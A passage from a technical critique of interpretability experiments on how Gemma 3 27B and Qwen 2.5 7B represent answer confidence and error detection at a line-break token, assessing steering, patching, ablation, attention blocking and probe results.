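| Steering at strength 5 | 0.992 and 0.994 | 0.91 and 1.10 |
| Clean run against corrupted answer | 0.999 | 0.94 |
| Original against average activation | 0.999 | 0.995 |

They conclude that all of these are well within the natural range. However, steering at strength 5 is not well within it. A cosine of 0.998 corresponds to an angle of 3.6 degrees, while 0.992 and 0.994 correspond to 7.3 and 6.3 degrees. The lengths are inside the range but close to its edges. Steering at strength 2 stays within the natural range for both cosine and length and also changed the ratings, so the steering result doesn't depend on the stronger setting.

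The researchers say the check covers four interventions, but the table of results omits swaps. Swaps would pass automatically on these measures, because the difference between a donor's activation and a recipient's is a difference between two natural trials, which is how the researchers defined the range. The unnatural part of a swap is the combination of the donor's activation with the recipient's tokens, which neither measure can detect.

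The check can detect little in general, because even an activation computed from a meaningless answer passes it. Corrupting the answer made the rating collapse, yet the line break's activation still had a cosine of 0.999 with the clean one.

Activations at the same position share a very large common part. Suppose that part has length 100, and each trial adds its own deviation of length 3 at right angles to it. Two trials whose deviations point in opposite directions would still have a cosine similarity of (10,000 − 9)/(10,000 + 9), or about 0.998. If we subtract the common part first, the cosine becomes −1.

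Distances are also more informative than cosines. Two natural trials at the edge of both ranges, with a cosine of 0.998 and a length ratio of 1.10, are about 12% of an activation's length apart. Steering at strength 5 moves the activation farther, by 15%.

A better measure would take into account how much activations normally vary in each direction. Mahalanobis distance does this:

$$D^2 = (x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)$$

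Here *μ* is the average activation and *Σ* is the covariance matrix, which describes how much the activations vary in each direction. A shift of 3 units counts as 1 in a direction where the standard deviation is 3, but as 30 where it is 0.1. With 3,000 trials and 5,376 entries per activation, *Σ* has no inverse, so a researcher would first have to reduce the activations to a few hundred principal directions and separately measure whatever lies outside them.

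Another option is to compare the steered activation's distance to the nearest natural activation with the usual distance between natural neighbours. This comparison has to exclude the trial's own clean activation, or a steered activation will always seem to have a close neighbour.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, compare whole sets of intervened and natural activations using Earth Mover's Distance, the least average movement needed to turn one set into the other. Their baseline is the distance between two natural sets. Three common kinds of intervention exceeded this baseline, including adding the difference between two average activations, which is how Kumaran and colleagues steer. For confidence, the best comparison would be between activations steered towards high confidence and natural activations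 from high-confidence trials.

### Dormant pathways

Activations outside the normal range aren't always a problem. Grant and colleagues call a departure harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, and pernicious if it switches on a pathway that natural inputs never use, so that the model gives the expected output for the wrong reason.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can happen when researchers patch only one direction of an activation. Their smallest example is a network that copies its input. For an input *x*, its three hidden values are (*x*, 0, *x*), and its output is twice the second value plus the third. The third value carries the signal, the second is dormant because it is always zero, and the first does not affect the output.

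Patching from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1, along the direction that combines the front and middle values equally, changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5 because the patch uses the difference in the unread front value to change the dormant middle value. The patch appears to have replaced the signal, but the last value is still 1.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small, on sentences where the model must choose between two names. They searched for the direction in one MLP layer that changed the choice most effectively. Patching along it reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. When they removed the part of the direction that the layer's output weights map to zero, the reduction dropped to 13.5%. Patching the entire MLP activation slightly strengthened the preference. A direction in the residual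 stream kept most of its effect under the same test, with a reduction of 140.7% before the removal and 127.5% after it. A reduction above 100% means that the model favours the wrong name on average.

They argue that the residual stream is safer because everything computed at the last token passes through it, so no earlier component can bypass the patch. This argument applies only partly to the line break, because later tokens can still attend directly to the answer without going through the line break's residual stream.

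In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" for such directions, which they think reflect how a network distributes information, because natural variation in activations often includes parts that later weights ignore. They also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak, since patches in the MLP layers changed at most 4.2% of the model's choices. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually contribute to a choice, so a patch to one component that removes half of the model's preference matters even if that patch alone rarely changes the choice.

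The reply also applies the removal test to the last value in the small network, which does carry the signal. Wu and colleagues calculate that removing the ignored part lowers the output from 5 to 1.8, so the test would reject a genuine direction. But they leave the remaining vector at its shortened length. Rescaling it to length 1, as the original definition of a patch requires, gives an output of 5 again. The misleading direction also gives 5 after removal and rescaling, so the test can't distinguish the two in this network.

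The dispute matters less for the confidence experiments because they don't search for a direction. In the small network, the difference between the averages for large and small inputs has no dormant part, since the middle value is zero in both. A swap also keeps the middle value at zero, because it replaces the whole activation.

In a network with thresholds, adding an average difference can still activate a unit that no natural input activates. Grant and colleagues construct a network that sorts inputs into classes A and B. One hidden unit adds two of its inputs, subtracts two others and activates only if the result is positive. The result is never above zero for natural class A inputs, and it is −1 or −2 for class B inputs. Adding the average difference between the classes to one of the B inputs raises the result to 0.5, which activates the unit, and this unit alone makes the network classify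 the input as A. When Grant and colleagues move the altered activation back to the nearest point among those for class A, the unit becomes inactive and the network no longer classifies the input as A.

### Which of the confidence tests are exposed

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, measured how well researchers can detect this problem. They planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. Because the pathways were inactive on every test prompt, Liu and Chen could switch them off to see exactly which successful interventions depended on them.

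Distance from natural activations did not reliably distinguish successes through a planted pathway from genuine ones. On a task where the model chooses between "he" and "she", nearest-neighbour distance identified planted-pathway successes with an AUROC of 0.21 to 0.46, which is worse than chance. Those interventions often lay closer to natural activations than genuine successes did, possibly because the pathways let small, ordinary-looking changes change the decision. Mahalanobis distance did better in some models but was inconsistent. More precise distance measures would therefore show more accurately how unusual the steered activations are, but they wouldn't settle whether the effect comes from the model's normal mechanism.

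A test based on later layers worked better. Liu and Chen reran each intervention while holding every later MLP neuron within the range it has in natural runs with the same output, then measured how much of the model's preference disappeared. This identified the planted pathways with an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathways drove individual neurons outside their normal range. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models.

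In the unmodified models, this test flagged none of the successful patches that replaced a whole activation and at most 0.2% of those that added an average difference, even though the added amount was sometimes five times the natural gap. This is reassuring for both swaps and steering, but the test only covers pathways that show up in single neurons. The tasks were two-way choices about grammar and names, and most of the prompts between which activations were swapped differed in only one respect, whereas the donors and recipients in the confidence experiment had entirely different questions.

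Of the confidence tests, swaps are the least likely to have effects that come from general disruption, because each inserted activation comes from a real run and only the context around it is different. Restoration also inserts a real activation, but into a prompt whose answer consists of vectors that match no word, so later layers may already be in an unusual state. Steering is the most likely to have such effects, especially at strength 5, because the activation it produces never occurred in any run.

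Both Grant and colleagues and Liu and Chen stress that a departure from natural activations harms some conclusions and not others. Steering supports the claim that a change at the line break *can* alter the rating, whichever pathway the effect takes. But if the effect takes a normally dormant pathway, that would undermine the claim that Gemma normally reads its confidence from that direction.

A researcher could test the stronger claim by steering at the line break while clamping later neurons within the ranges they have in natural trials that received the same rating. Liu and Chen clamped neurons only at the last token, but this test would also have to clamp them at the line break and the rating instructions, since the signal may pass through any of those tokens. If steering still moved the rating as far as it did without clamping, an abnormal response in individual neurons could not be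 the cause.

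## Testing whether the model needs the token

Restoring, swapping or steering the activation at the line break changes Gemma's rating, but Gemma might rate its answers just as well without that activation, because later tokens can also attend to the answer directly. To test whether the model needs the line break, researchers have to remove that token's information from an otherwise intact run.

### What removal and restoration can each detect

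*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes AND gates, which need all their inputs, OR gates, which need only one, and ADDER gates, which sum their inputs. Suppose the rating depends on the line break and one other route, and that it scores 1 when intact and 0 when lost.

| Combination | Restore only the line break (from 0) | Remove only the line break (from 1) | Remove both (from 1) |
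|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ADDER, equal shares | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

*Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) explains that removal starts with every input switched on, while restoration starts with every input switched off. Removing one input therefore changes the output of an AND gate but not of an OR gate, and restoring one input changes only the OR gate's output. Both methods detect the inputs of an ADDER gate.

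### Replacing the activation with an average

Kumaran and colleagues test for dependence with mean ablation, which replaces an activation with its average over many trials. They wrote the average from the balanced calibration set (50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence trials) over the activation in each test trial:

$$x_p^{\ell} \leftarrow \frac{1}{100}\sum_{c=1}^{100} x_{p,c}^{\ell}$$

Here *c* runs over the calibration trials. Every test trial then has the same activation at position *p* after layer *ℓ*, so it carries no information specific to that trial's question or answer. The researchers ablated one layer at a time at the line break, the next-token control and the final prompt token, with 400 trials for each combination of layer and position.

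They measured the share of first tokens that changed and the change in the logit difference. They did not measure the average change in the rating, which would be misleading because high ratings might fall and low ones rise by similar amounts.

Kumaran and colleagues report that ablation at the line break partly disrupted the ratings, and that the effect peaked at layer 25, as it did for restoration. Ablation at the next-token control had no effect. At the final prompt token, the disruption rose after layer 30. They show the size of these effects only as plotted curves.

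Removing the line break and restoring it each had a partial effect. This fits something closer to an ADDER gate, in which the line break supplies part of the evidence for a rating, better than a pure AND or OR gate. Removing the line break would have done nothing in an OR gate, and restoring it would have done nothing in an AND gate. However, the restoration experiment used only high-confidence trials and a meaningless answer, so the two effects aren't shares of the same quantity.

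The share of changed first tokens should also be compared with a ceiling. If researchers ablate the final prompt token after the last layer, every trial gets the same logits and therefore the same rating. Trials that already had that rating count as unchanged, even though the model has lost all information about them. If 40% of trials already had it, a complete loss of information would change only 60% of the ratings. If ablating the line break then changed 20% of the ratings, that would be a third of the ceiling.

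Neither measure shows whether the ratings got worse. If Gemma rates a wrong answer at 0.85 and ablation lowers this to 0.75, the first token has changed, but the rating has improved. Comparing the AUROC before and after ablation would show whether the model lost information that helped it separate correct answers from wrong ones.

### What the average puts in place of the signal

Kumaran and colleagues argue that the average activation isn't a neutral confidence signal, just as averaging the word embeddings of "brilliant" and "terrible" doesn't give the embedding of "mediocre".

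Their steering experiment suggests otherwise. It steered along the difference between the average high-confidence and average low-confidence activations. An average over equal numbers of high- and low-confidence trials lies halfway between those two averages. If later layers respond to the activation's position along roughly this direction, as the steering results suggest, ablation gives them an intermediate value.

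If the average acts as a middling signal, ablation would pull high ratings down and low ratings up. This would still show that Gemma uses the line break, but the change would come from adding a false signal as well as removing the real one. The measured effect would also depend on the choice of trials, because trials with middling original ratings would barely change. Plotting the ratings after ablation against the original ratings would distinguish this effect from general disruption. A middling signal should move the ratings towards the centre of the scale, whereas general disruption should scatter them or push them all towards one class.

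### Why ablating one layer may remove too little

Ablating the line break after layer 25 leaves its earlier activations in place, and later tokens have already received information from them. From layer 26 on, the line break can also attend to the answer again and recover part of the lost information. Kumaran and colleagues give this as one of two possible reasons why the disruption was only partial. The other is that alternative pathways in the model compensate for the loss.

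Ablating the line break in every layer at once would distinguish the two explanations. Later tokens could then get no trial-specific information from it, so any rating that survived would have to rely on other tokens.

### How redundancy hides a contribution

Kumaran and colleagues state that if ablation has no effect, the position isn't necessary for reporting confidence. This is correct, but a model can use a position without needing it. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* notes that removing one connection from an OR gate can cause a change so small that researchers ignore it. Heimersheim and Nanda give backup attention heads as an example of redundant components. A null result can therefore mean either that the position contributes nothing or that another position supplies the same information.

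In a reasoning model, Kumaran and colleagues found that restoring the line break affected the confidence rating but ablating it did not, which is the pattern of an OR gate.

Joint ablation can reveal such a contribution. The researcher ablates A alone, B alone and then both, and compares the effects, *E*:

$$I = E_{AB} - E_A - E_B$$

For the gates in the table above, *I* is 1 for OR, 0 for ADDER and −1 for AND. Suppose ablating the line break changes 5% of ratings, ablating another token changes 10%, and ablating both changes 40%. The joint effect exceeds the sum of the separate effects by 25 percentage points, which suggests that each token can partly compensate for the loss of the other.

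Kumaran and colleagues found such an excess in their study of error detection when they ablated the line break and the last answer token together.

Ablating two positions may do more damage than ablating one, whatever they hold, so a researcher should also ablate the second token together with the next-token control as a comparison. The choice of layers also matters, because the line break gets its information about the answer from the answer tokens. Ablating the answer tokens in an early layer therefore already damages the line break, and ablating the line break as well will seem to add little.

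### Cutting the connections between tokens

Attention blocking removes a connection between two tokens and leaves both activations in place. One attention head's output for token *t* is

$$o_t = \sum_{s \le t} \alpha_{t,s}\, v_s$$

where *v* is a vector computed from the activation of token *s*, and *α* is the attention weight from *t* to *s*. Kumaran and colleagues set this weight to zero for chosen pairs of tokens, in every head within a range of layers. They adopted the method from Geva and colleagues' work on factual recall. Because other tokens can still attend to *s*, researchers can use it to test one route at a time.

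For the short prompt, which asks for a digit from 0 to 9, the researchers blocked attention over 12 consecutive layers and moved this window through the model. Blocking a single layer would probably do little, because information blocked in layer 30 can still reach the token in layer 31. They ran 500 trials.

| Attention blocked | Ratings changed | Peak |
|---|---|---|
| From the final prompt token to the question and answer | About 10% | None above the control |
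| From the final prompt token to the next-token control | About 10% | Control condition |
| From the final prompt token to the line break | About 21% | Layers 30 to 36 |
| From the line break to the answer, or to its last token only | About 20% | Layers 22 to 28 |

With 500 trials, the standard errors on 21% and 10% are about 1.8 and 1.3 percentage points, so chance can't explain the difference. In the control, roughly one rating in ten changes when the final prompt token can't attend to a token that seems to matter little. Many of these changes probably occur when the model is nearly tied between neighbouring digits. The excess over the control, about 11 percentage points, is therefore a better measure of the line break's effect than the full 21%.

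Blocking the line break from the last answer token changed about as many ratings as blocking it from the whole answer. The line break therefore seems to get most of its information from the last answer token. However, many answers are so short that the last token makes up much of the answer.

The layers in the table are the centres of the windows. A window centred on layer 30 covers roughly layers 24 to 35, and one centred on layer 36 covers layers 30 to 41. If the same few layers are responsible throughout a peak, they must lie inside every window that produces it. On that assumption, the final prompt token reads from the line break at about layers 30 to 35, and the line break reads from the answer at about layers 22 to 27. This fits the finding that restoration and swaps at the line break worked best at layers 25 and 26, because by then the line break has collected much of its information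 and the final prompt token has not yet read it.

This is the best evidence that Gemma uses the line break in an ordinary run, because the ratings changed when the researchers cut just one connection, without corrupting the answer or inserting a foreign activation.

The next-token control may be too weak, though. Some attention heads might give line breaks a large weight for reasons unrelated to confidence, and zeroing a large weight changes a head's output more than zeroing a small one. The line break after the question would be a fairer control because it is the same token. If blocking the final prompt token from attending to that line break also changed 21% of ratings, the original result would be weak evidence about confidence.

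### The same test in the long prompt

In the ten-class prompt, blocking the final prompt token from the line break had no effect. Kumaran and colleagues attribute this to the indirect routes through the instruction tokens. They then blocked whole groups of tokens.

| Attention blocked | Ratings changed |
|---|---|
| From the final prompt token to the question, the answer or both | About 10%, same as the control |
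| From all later tokens to the line break | 20% |
| From all tokens to the last answer token | 50% |
| From all tokens except the line break to the last answer token | 20% |
| From all tokens to the answer | 70% |
| From all tokens except the line break to the answer | 40% |

Blocking every later token from attending to the line break changed 20% of ratings, while blocking only the final prompt token had no effect. This supports the explanation that information takes an indirect route. The control is weaker than in the short prompt because it blocks only the final prompt token from attending to the next-token control. Cutting a hundred connections is likely to disturb the model more than cutting one, so some of the 20% could be due to general disruption. A proper control would block every later token from attending to the next-token control.

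When no token could attend to the answer, 30% of the ratings stayed the same. Gemma could still rate the question's difficulty or fall back on a class it often uses, and either would match the original rating in some trials. So we should expect this test to change at most 70% of the ratings.

### What the remaining 40% implies

When only the line break could read the answer, information about the answer had to pass through it to reach the rating. Keeping this route open reduced the share of Gemma's ratings that changed from 70% to 40%. Perhaps 10 of the remaining 40 percentage points reflect changes that even a harmless block causes. The rest suggest that, in an ordinary run, tokens after the line break also take information directly from the answer and that this information affects the rating.

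The results for the long prompt show the effect of removing two routes together, one through the line break and one directly from the answer to later tokens.

| Routes available | Ratings changed |
|---|---|
| Both | 0% |
| Direct reading by later tokens only | 20% |
| Line break only | 40% |
| Neither | 70% |

Removing the line break causes a loss of 20 points when direct reading is available and 30 (70 − 40) when it isn't, an average of 25. Removing direct reading causes a loss of 40 points when the line break is available and 50 (70 − 20) when it isn't, an average of 45. By this calculation, the line break accounts for 25 of the 70 points, or a little over a third. Subtracting 10 points from each of the three blocked conditions to account for harmless changes gives 20 of 60, or exactly a third.

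Removing both routes changed 70% of ratings, while the effects of removing each one alone add up to 60%. The 10-point excess is a sign of mild redundancy, and it grows to 20 points if we subtract the harmless changes. The model can evidently compensate to some extent for the loss of either route, which helps explain why ablation at the line break had only a partial effect.

This calculation is rough. A changed first token might mean a shift of one class or nine, and shares of changed ratings don't have to add up like quantities of information. Blocking direct reading also cuts many more connections than blocking the line break, which probably exaggerates the direct route's share. Kumaran and colleagues describe these blocks without saying which layers they covered, so information could have got through in any layers left unblocked.

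Even so, these numbers fit poorly with the claim that retrieval from the line break is the dominant pathway in this prompt. They fit better with the line break contributing substantially alongside other routes that together matter at least as much. The broader idea of cached retrieval could still be right if those routes also carry a stored judgement. The last answer token is the obvious candidate for storing one, since steering works there and hiding it alone changed half of the ratings.

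### Whether just-in-time computation is ruled out

Kumaran and colleagues conclude that their blocking experiments rule out just-in-time computation. In the long prompt, they blocked attention from the final prompt token to the question and answer at all layers, and this changed no more ratings than the control did. If the model computed the rating at that token solely from direct attention to the question and answer, the block should have disrupted the rating. It didn't, so we can reject that version of the hypothesis.

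A weaker version is still possible, because a null result from blocking has the same two interpretations as a null result from ablation. The final prompt token might normally read the answer directly but not need to, because the same information is available at the line break or among the instructions. Kumaran and colleagues use this argument to explain why blocking the final prompt token from reading the line break had no effect in the long prompt. If redundancy can hide the line break's contribution there, it can also hide a contribution from direct reading. They also caution, following Geva and colleagues, that blocking doesn't undo transfers in earlier layers.

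The short prompt partly answers this objection. With few tokens in between, blocking the final prompt token from the line break has a clear effect, while blocking it from the question and answer still has none. But each block covered only 12 layers, so the final token could have read the answer in the other 50. A follow-up could block it from the line break, question and answer together, in all layers. If this changed many more ratings than blocking the line break alone, it would show that the model can read the question and answer directly when the line break is unavailable.

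A more serious problem is that the model could evaluate its answer while processing the rating instructions. In the long prompt, these begin with "Classify your confidence", so nearly all of the instruction tokens can attend to the request as well as to the question and answer. Blocking only the final prompt token's attention to the question and answer would not prevent this evaluation. The model would still be judging its confidence only after the request, which is the main claim of the just-in-time hypothesis.

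The remaining 40% suggests that tokens after the line break read the answer and influence the rating. Blocking the final prompt token alone from the answer did almost nothing, so the instruction tokens are probably the ones reading it. The model might be evaluating the answer at those tokens, or it might be copying an evaluation it had already stored at the last answer token. The existing blocking experiments can't distinguish these cases. In discussing the limits of their work, Kumaran and colleagues narrow the claim to ruling out just-in-time computation *at the final prompt token*, and say that the route through the instructions in long prompts is still open. The evidence supports this narrower claim much better than the general one.

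### An experiment that would decide

The decisive test would stop every token after the line break from attending to the question or the answer, in every layer, while the line break could still attend to both. Blocking the question matters because computing whether an answer fits a question requires information about both. In the condition that produced the 40%, the instruction tokens could still attend to the question.

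A researcher would run the following conditions on the same trials and score the ratings by how well they match the original ratings and by their AUROC.

| What tokens after the line break can read | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Everything except an equally long stretch of unrelated text | How much blocking alone disturbs the ratings |
| The line break, but not the question or answer | Whether the line break is enough |
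| The line break and last answer token, but not the rest of the question and answer | Whether a second stored signal makes up the difference |
| The question and answer, but not the line break | Whether the model can manage without the line break |

The unrelated text would have to come before the question, so the prompt would need a longer opening. The answers should have at least three tokens, because the last token of a one-token answer such as "form" is the entire answer.

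If ratings didn't get worse with only the line break available, the instruction tokens wouldn't need to read the question or answer, and the case against just-in-time computation would extend to every token after the request. If ratings got worse but recovered once the last answer token was also available, Gemma would probably be storing relevant information at both tokens. If they recovered only when the instruction tokens could read the full question and answer, some of the evaluation would be happening after the request.

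The 40% result makes the first outcome unlikely for the long prompt. The second seems somewhat more likely than the third, because the last answer token accounts for so much of the effect of hiding the answer.

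## Testing the token's role in error detection

All the interventions so far changed one output, the confidence rating. Later layers may therefore use the line break only when the model is prompted for a rating. But if the line break holds an assessment of the answer, it should also affect other behaviours that depend on one, such as admitting a mistake or replacing a wrong answer. Kumaran and colleagues look at both behaviours in their study of error detection.

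A verdict of right or wrong is still quite close to a rating. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) even defines a model's confidence by its verdict:

$$c = \sigma(\ell_{\text{True}} - \ell_{\text{False}})$$

Here *ℓ* is the combined logit of the tokens that express each verdict, and *σ* converts the difference between these logits into a probability. An effect on revision would suggest a broader role for the line break than an effect on the verdict would.

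### Answering, verifying and revising

Gemma 3 27B first answered 7,227 TriviaQA questions and rated its confidence in each answer. A second prompt showed it the question and its own answer, followed by a line break and an instruction to verify the answer with "Y" or "N". A third prompt added this verdict and asked what Gemma believed the correct answer was. The researchers recorded activations at the line break in the verification prompt.

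Gemma's accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2% after revision. It always chose its most probable next token, so random resampling can't explain the gain.

Gemma endorsed about 98% of its correct answers and about 69% of its 1,764 wrong ones, flagging only the other 540 as errors. It then changed 97% of the wrong answers it had flagged and 27% of those it had endorsed. Some of this difference may come from the wording of the third prompt, which included Gemma's earlier verdict. An "N" in the prompt is an obvious cue to change the answer, regardless of what is stored at the line break.

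### Measuring error detection with d′

A model that always replies "Y" endorses every correct answer but detects no errors. Researchers therefore need a measure that separates the ability to tell right from wrong from a general preference for one reply. Kumaran and colleagues use d′ ("d-prime"), from signal detection theory:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

*H* is the share of correct answers the model endorses, and *F* is the share of wrong answers it endorses. The function *z* converts a share into the value below which that share of a standard normal distribution lies, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28.

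Suppose a model endorses 90% of its correct answers and 50% of its wrong ones. Its d′ is 1.28 − 0, or 1.28. A more lenient model that endorses 98% and 78% has a d′ of 2.05 − 0.77, which is also 1.28. A d′ of zero means the model endorses right and wrong answers equally often. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses a version of d′ to evaluate open-ended answers, partly because it controls for bias.

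Gemma's d′ was 1.67, so it can detect errors despite its strong preference for "Y". Kumaran and colleagues argue that a first-order system couldn't do this. That is true when there are two options, as in Fleming and Daw's example, but a trivia question has many possible answers. If the best candidate has a probability of 0.3 and every other candidate has less, a first-order system would choose the best one and could still correctly judge that it is probably wrong.

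The wrong answers alone provide better evidence. Among them, the answer's mean log-probability was no better than chance at predicting which errors Gemma would flag (AUROC 0.48), while the stated confidence reached 0.74.

### Predicting the verdict from the line break

The researchers trained linear probes on activations at the line break and compared them with a regression on behavioural measures. To predict the verdict, the regression used the answer's log-probability, the stated confidence and whether the answer was correct. To predict revisions, it used the verdict's log-odds (the log-probability of "Y" minus that of "N") instead of correctness. The table gives AUROCs, with the probe at layer 30.

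| What is predicted | Trials | Behavioural baseline | Line break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict, all answers | 7,223 | 0.908 | 0.986 |
| Verdict, wrong answers only | 1,764 | 0.715 | 0.958 |
| Whether Gemma changes a wrong answer | 1,764 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Whether a changed wrong answer becomes right | 856 | 0.475 | 0.614 |

The probe predicts the verdict with an AUROC of 0.986, using an activation that precedes the instruction to verify. Unlike the ratings study, this one includes a surface-feature control, a classifier that received only word statistics and the lengths of the question and answer. Its AUROC was 0.564, far too low for simple wording or length to explain the probe's success.

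Kumaran and colleagues conclude that stated confidence is a lossy readout of a richer internal signal. But the stated confidence comes from the earlier answering prompt, which favours the probe in this comparison. The change of prompt probably accounts for some of the apparent loss.

### Predicting which revisions succeed

The study's most ambitious claim is that the line break holds information about whether Gemma can fix an error. The evidence comes from the 856 wrong answers that Gemma changed, about a third of which it corrected.

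An AUROC of 0.614 means the probe ranks a successful revision above a failed one about 61 times in 100. With this many trials, the standard error is about 0.02, so the result is probably better than chance. The behavioural baseline of 0.475 is slightly worse than guessing, which is most likely noise. The fair comparison is therefore with 0.5, which leaves the probe an advantage of 0.11 instead of 0.14.

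The surface-feature control is also much less reassuring here, with an AUROC of 0.585 for whether the second answer was correct, close to the probe's 0.614. The researchers don't specify whether they computed the control's AUROC on the same 856 trials, and the surface features added nothing to the behavioural baseline. Still, a 0.03 advantage over surface features is weak evidence that a model can tell which errors it can fix. The grading also adds noise, because the second answers were often long and discursive, and GPT-4o's grades agreed with string matching on only 83.8% of them.

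Question difficulty is another possible explanation. A model that would answer a question correctly in six of 20 attempts is more likely to find the right answer on revision than one that never would. Kumaran and colleagues estimated difficulty by sampling 20 answers per question, and found that the probe still improved predictions of whether the second answer was correct (from an AUROC of 0.915 to 0.934). But those figures are so high that the analysis must have included the many correct answers that Gemma didn't change. It therefore doesn't show that adding the probe improves on difficulty alone for the 856 wrong answers that Gemma changed.

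A high AUROC for one target doesn't imply a high AUROC for another. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026, *The Knowing-Saying Gap*) found that in multi-step arithmetic, probes detected corrupted context almost perfectly but were uninformative about whether the final answer was right.

### Answers supplied by another model

Kumaran and colleagues also had Gemma verify wrong answers that GPT-4o had written for 1,929 of the questions. Some answers were plausible, some were on the right topic but clearly wrong, and some were unrelated to the question. Each appeared in the prompt as "The candidate's answer".

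| Answer | Wrong answers endorsed | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma's own | 59% | 1.78 |
| Plausible | 31% | 2.57 |
| Clearly wrong | 11% | 3.07 |
| Unrelated | 2% | 5.08 |

Gemma's verdicts therefore depend on how well the answer fits the question. Of the wrong answers, it most often accepted its own, but this need not reflect a bias towards its own answers. Its errors are the wrong answers most plausible to Gemma, while GPT-4o's errors were mostly on questions that Gemma had answered correctly.

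A verdict probe trained on Gemma's own answers also worked on the clearly wrong answers from GPT-4o, with an AUROC of 0.84. Gemma hadn't generated these answers, so it must be able to compute the signal the probe detects just from reading a question and an answer.

Probes predicted successful revisions much better here, with AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.86, and Kumaran and colleagues take this as support for their claim about fixable errors. But the probe still reached 0.81 with unrelated answers, which reveal almost nothing about the correct one. It was probably just detecting whether Gemma knew the answer to the question, which is useful information but not an evaluation of the answer given.

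### Restoring the line break

For the causal tests, the researchers used 1,000 trials and the same patching procedure as for ratings. Gemma's d′ on these trials was 1.17 before any intervention, well below the 1.67 for the full set, so the trials were probably not a simple random sample. Corrupting the answer reduced d′ to 0.09.

| Restored activation | Best layer | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Last answer token | 15 | 1.23 |
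| Line break | 30 | 0.89 |
| Next-token control | None | No recovery |
| Ninth token after the line break | None | No recovery |
| Final prompt token | 35 | 1.25 |

Restoring the line break recovered 0.80 of the 1.08 that corruption had removed, or 74%. Probes could also decode the verdict at the tokens just after the line break, but restoring the two of those positions that the researchers tested recovered nothing at any layer.

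This result is better evidence than the 24.3% recovery of the ratings, which could have occurred if the restored activation signaled only that a real answer was present. That signal alone would make Gemma endorse right and wrong answers alike, which shouldn't raise d′. The restored activation therefore seems to supply information that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

Question difficulty could still explain the recovery. Corruption lowered the verdict's average log-odds from 14.20 to −4.15, so Gemma probably rejected nearly every answer. When almost every verdict is "N", d′ can be close to zero even if the log-odds still differ between right and wrong answers. Difficulty alone could produce such a difference, because the question was intact. A signal that an answer was present might then raise the log-odds back to the range where difficulty affects the verdict. The researchers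 could check this by calculating the AUROC of the log-odds for separating right answers from wrong ones in the corrupted runs. If it is near 0.5, difficulty can't explain the recovery.

The experiment also measures only Gemma's verdict on its answer. Kumaran and colleagues don't report whether restoring or ablating the line break changes Gemma's revisions, so the evidence linking it to successful correction comes only from probes. A study of mathematical reasoning gives a reason for caution about that link. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) used a probe to predict, with an AUROC of 0.95, whether a line of reasoning would end in a wrong answer, but steering along the probe's direction raised accuracy by at most four percentage points. This doesn't contradict the result in Gemma, since a signal can make a model report an error without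 helping it find the right answer.

### Ablating one token or both

Ablating the line break alone had no detectable effect on error detection. Across all layers tested, d′ stayed within 0.062 of its clean value of 1.20. Ablating the last answer token severely impaired error detection, reducing d′ to −0.21 at layer 22. d′ returned to normal only when the researchers ablated at layer 30 or later.

The researchers then ablated both tokens together. At layer 27, d′ fell by 0.89 to 0.31, whereas the losses from ablating each token separately add up to at most 0.44. Ablating only the last answer token at that layer left d′ at 0.82. At layer 28, d′ was 0.58 with both tokens ablated and 1.05 with only the last answer token ablated.

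Ablating the line break alone partially disrupted ratings. The difference between ratings and verdicts may be partly due to the type of output, since a small loss of information can move a rating to a neighbouring class but rarely reverses a verdict when the log-odds average 14. However, the average log-odds also barely changed, by at most 0.90, so Gemma seems to depend less on the line break for the verdict than for the rating.

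Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the last answer token and the line break carry the evaluation redundantly. A less favourable reading is that the line break holds a side copy that matters only when the original is damaged, because later tokens normally use the last answer token. Both readings predict that restoring the line break helps, that ablating it alone does nothing, and that ablating both tokens does extra damage.

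The order of the layers in Gemma fits the side-copy view somewhat better. The extra damage from joint ablation is concentrated in layers 25 to 29 and disappears by layer 30, where restoration works best. In an intact run, the tokens of the verification instruction have apparently received the relevant information by then. The 74% recovery shows that later layers can read the line break after layer 30 when the rest of their information is corrupted, but not that they normally do.

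Attention blocking could help decide between the two readings. The test would stop later tokens from attending to the line break in an intact verification prompt, then compare the effect with blocking attention to the next-token control. The study doesn't report this test, or a joint ablation of the last answer token and the next-token control. In the ratings study, blocking later tokens' attention to the line break changed 20% of ratings, so Gemma probably uses it in at least one kind of intact prompt. For the verdict, the evidence so far supports calling the line break a backup.

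### Replication in Qwen and on another task

Qwen 2.5 7B showed the same causal pattern on TriviaQA. Corruption reduced its d′ from 1.44 to 0.83, a much smaller fall than in Gemma, probably because the question alone still indicated its difficulty. Restoring the line break at layer 15 raised d′ to 1.25, recovering about 70% of the loss, while restoring the next-token control had no effect. Ablating the line break alone changed d′ by at most 0.14. Ablating both the line break and the last answer token at layer 15 left d′ at 0.45, compared with 0.93 after ablating only the last answer token.

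In Qwen, restoration and joint ablation have clear effects at the same layer, so the objection about layer order in Gemma doesn't apply. This makes the redundancy account more plausible for the smaller model.

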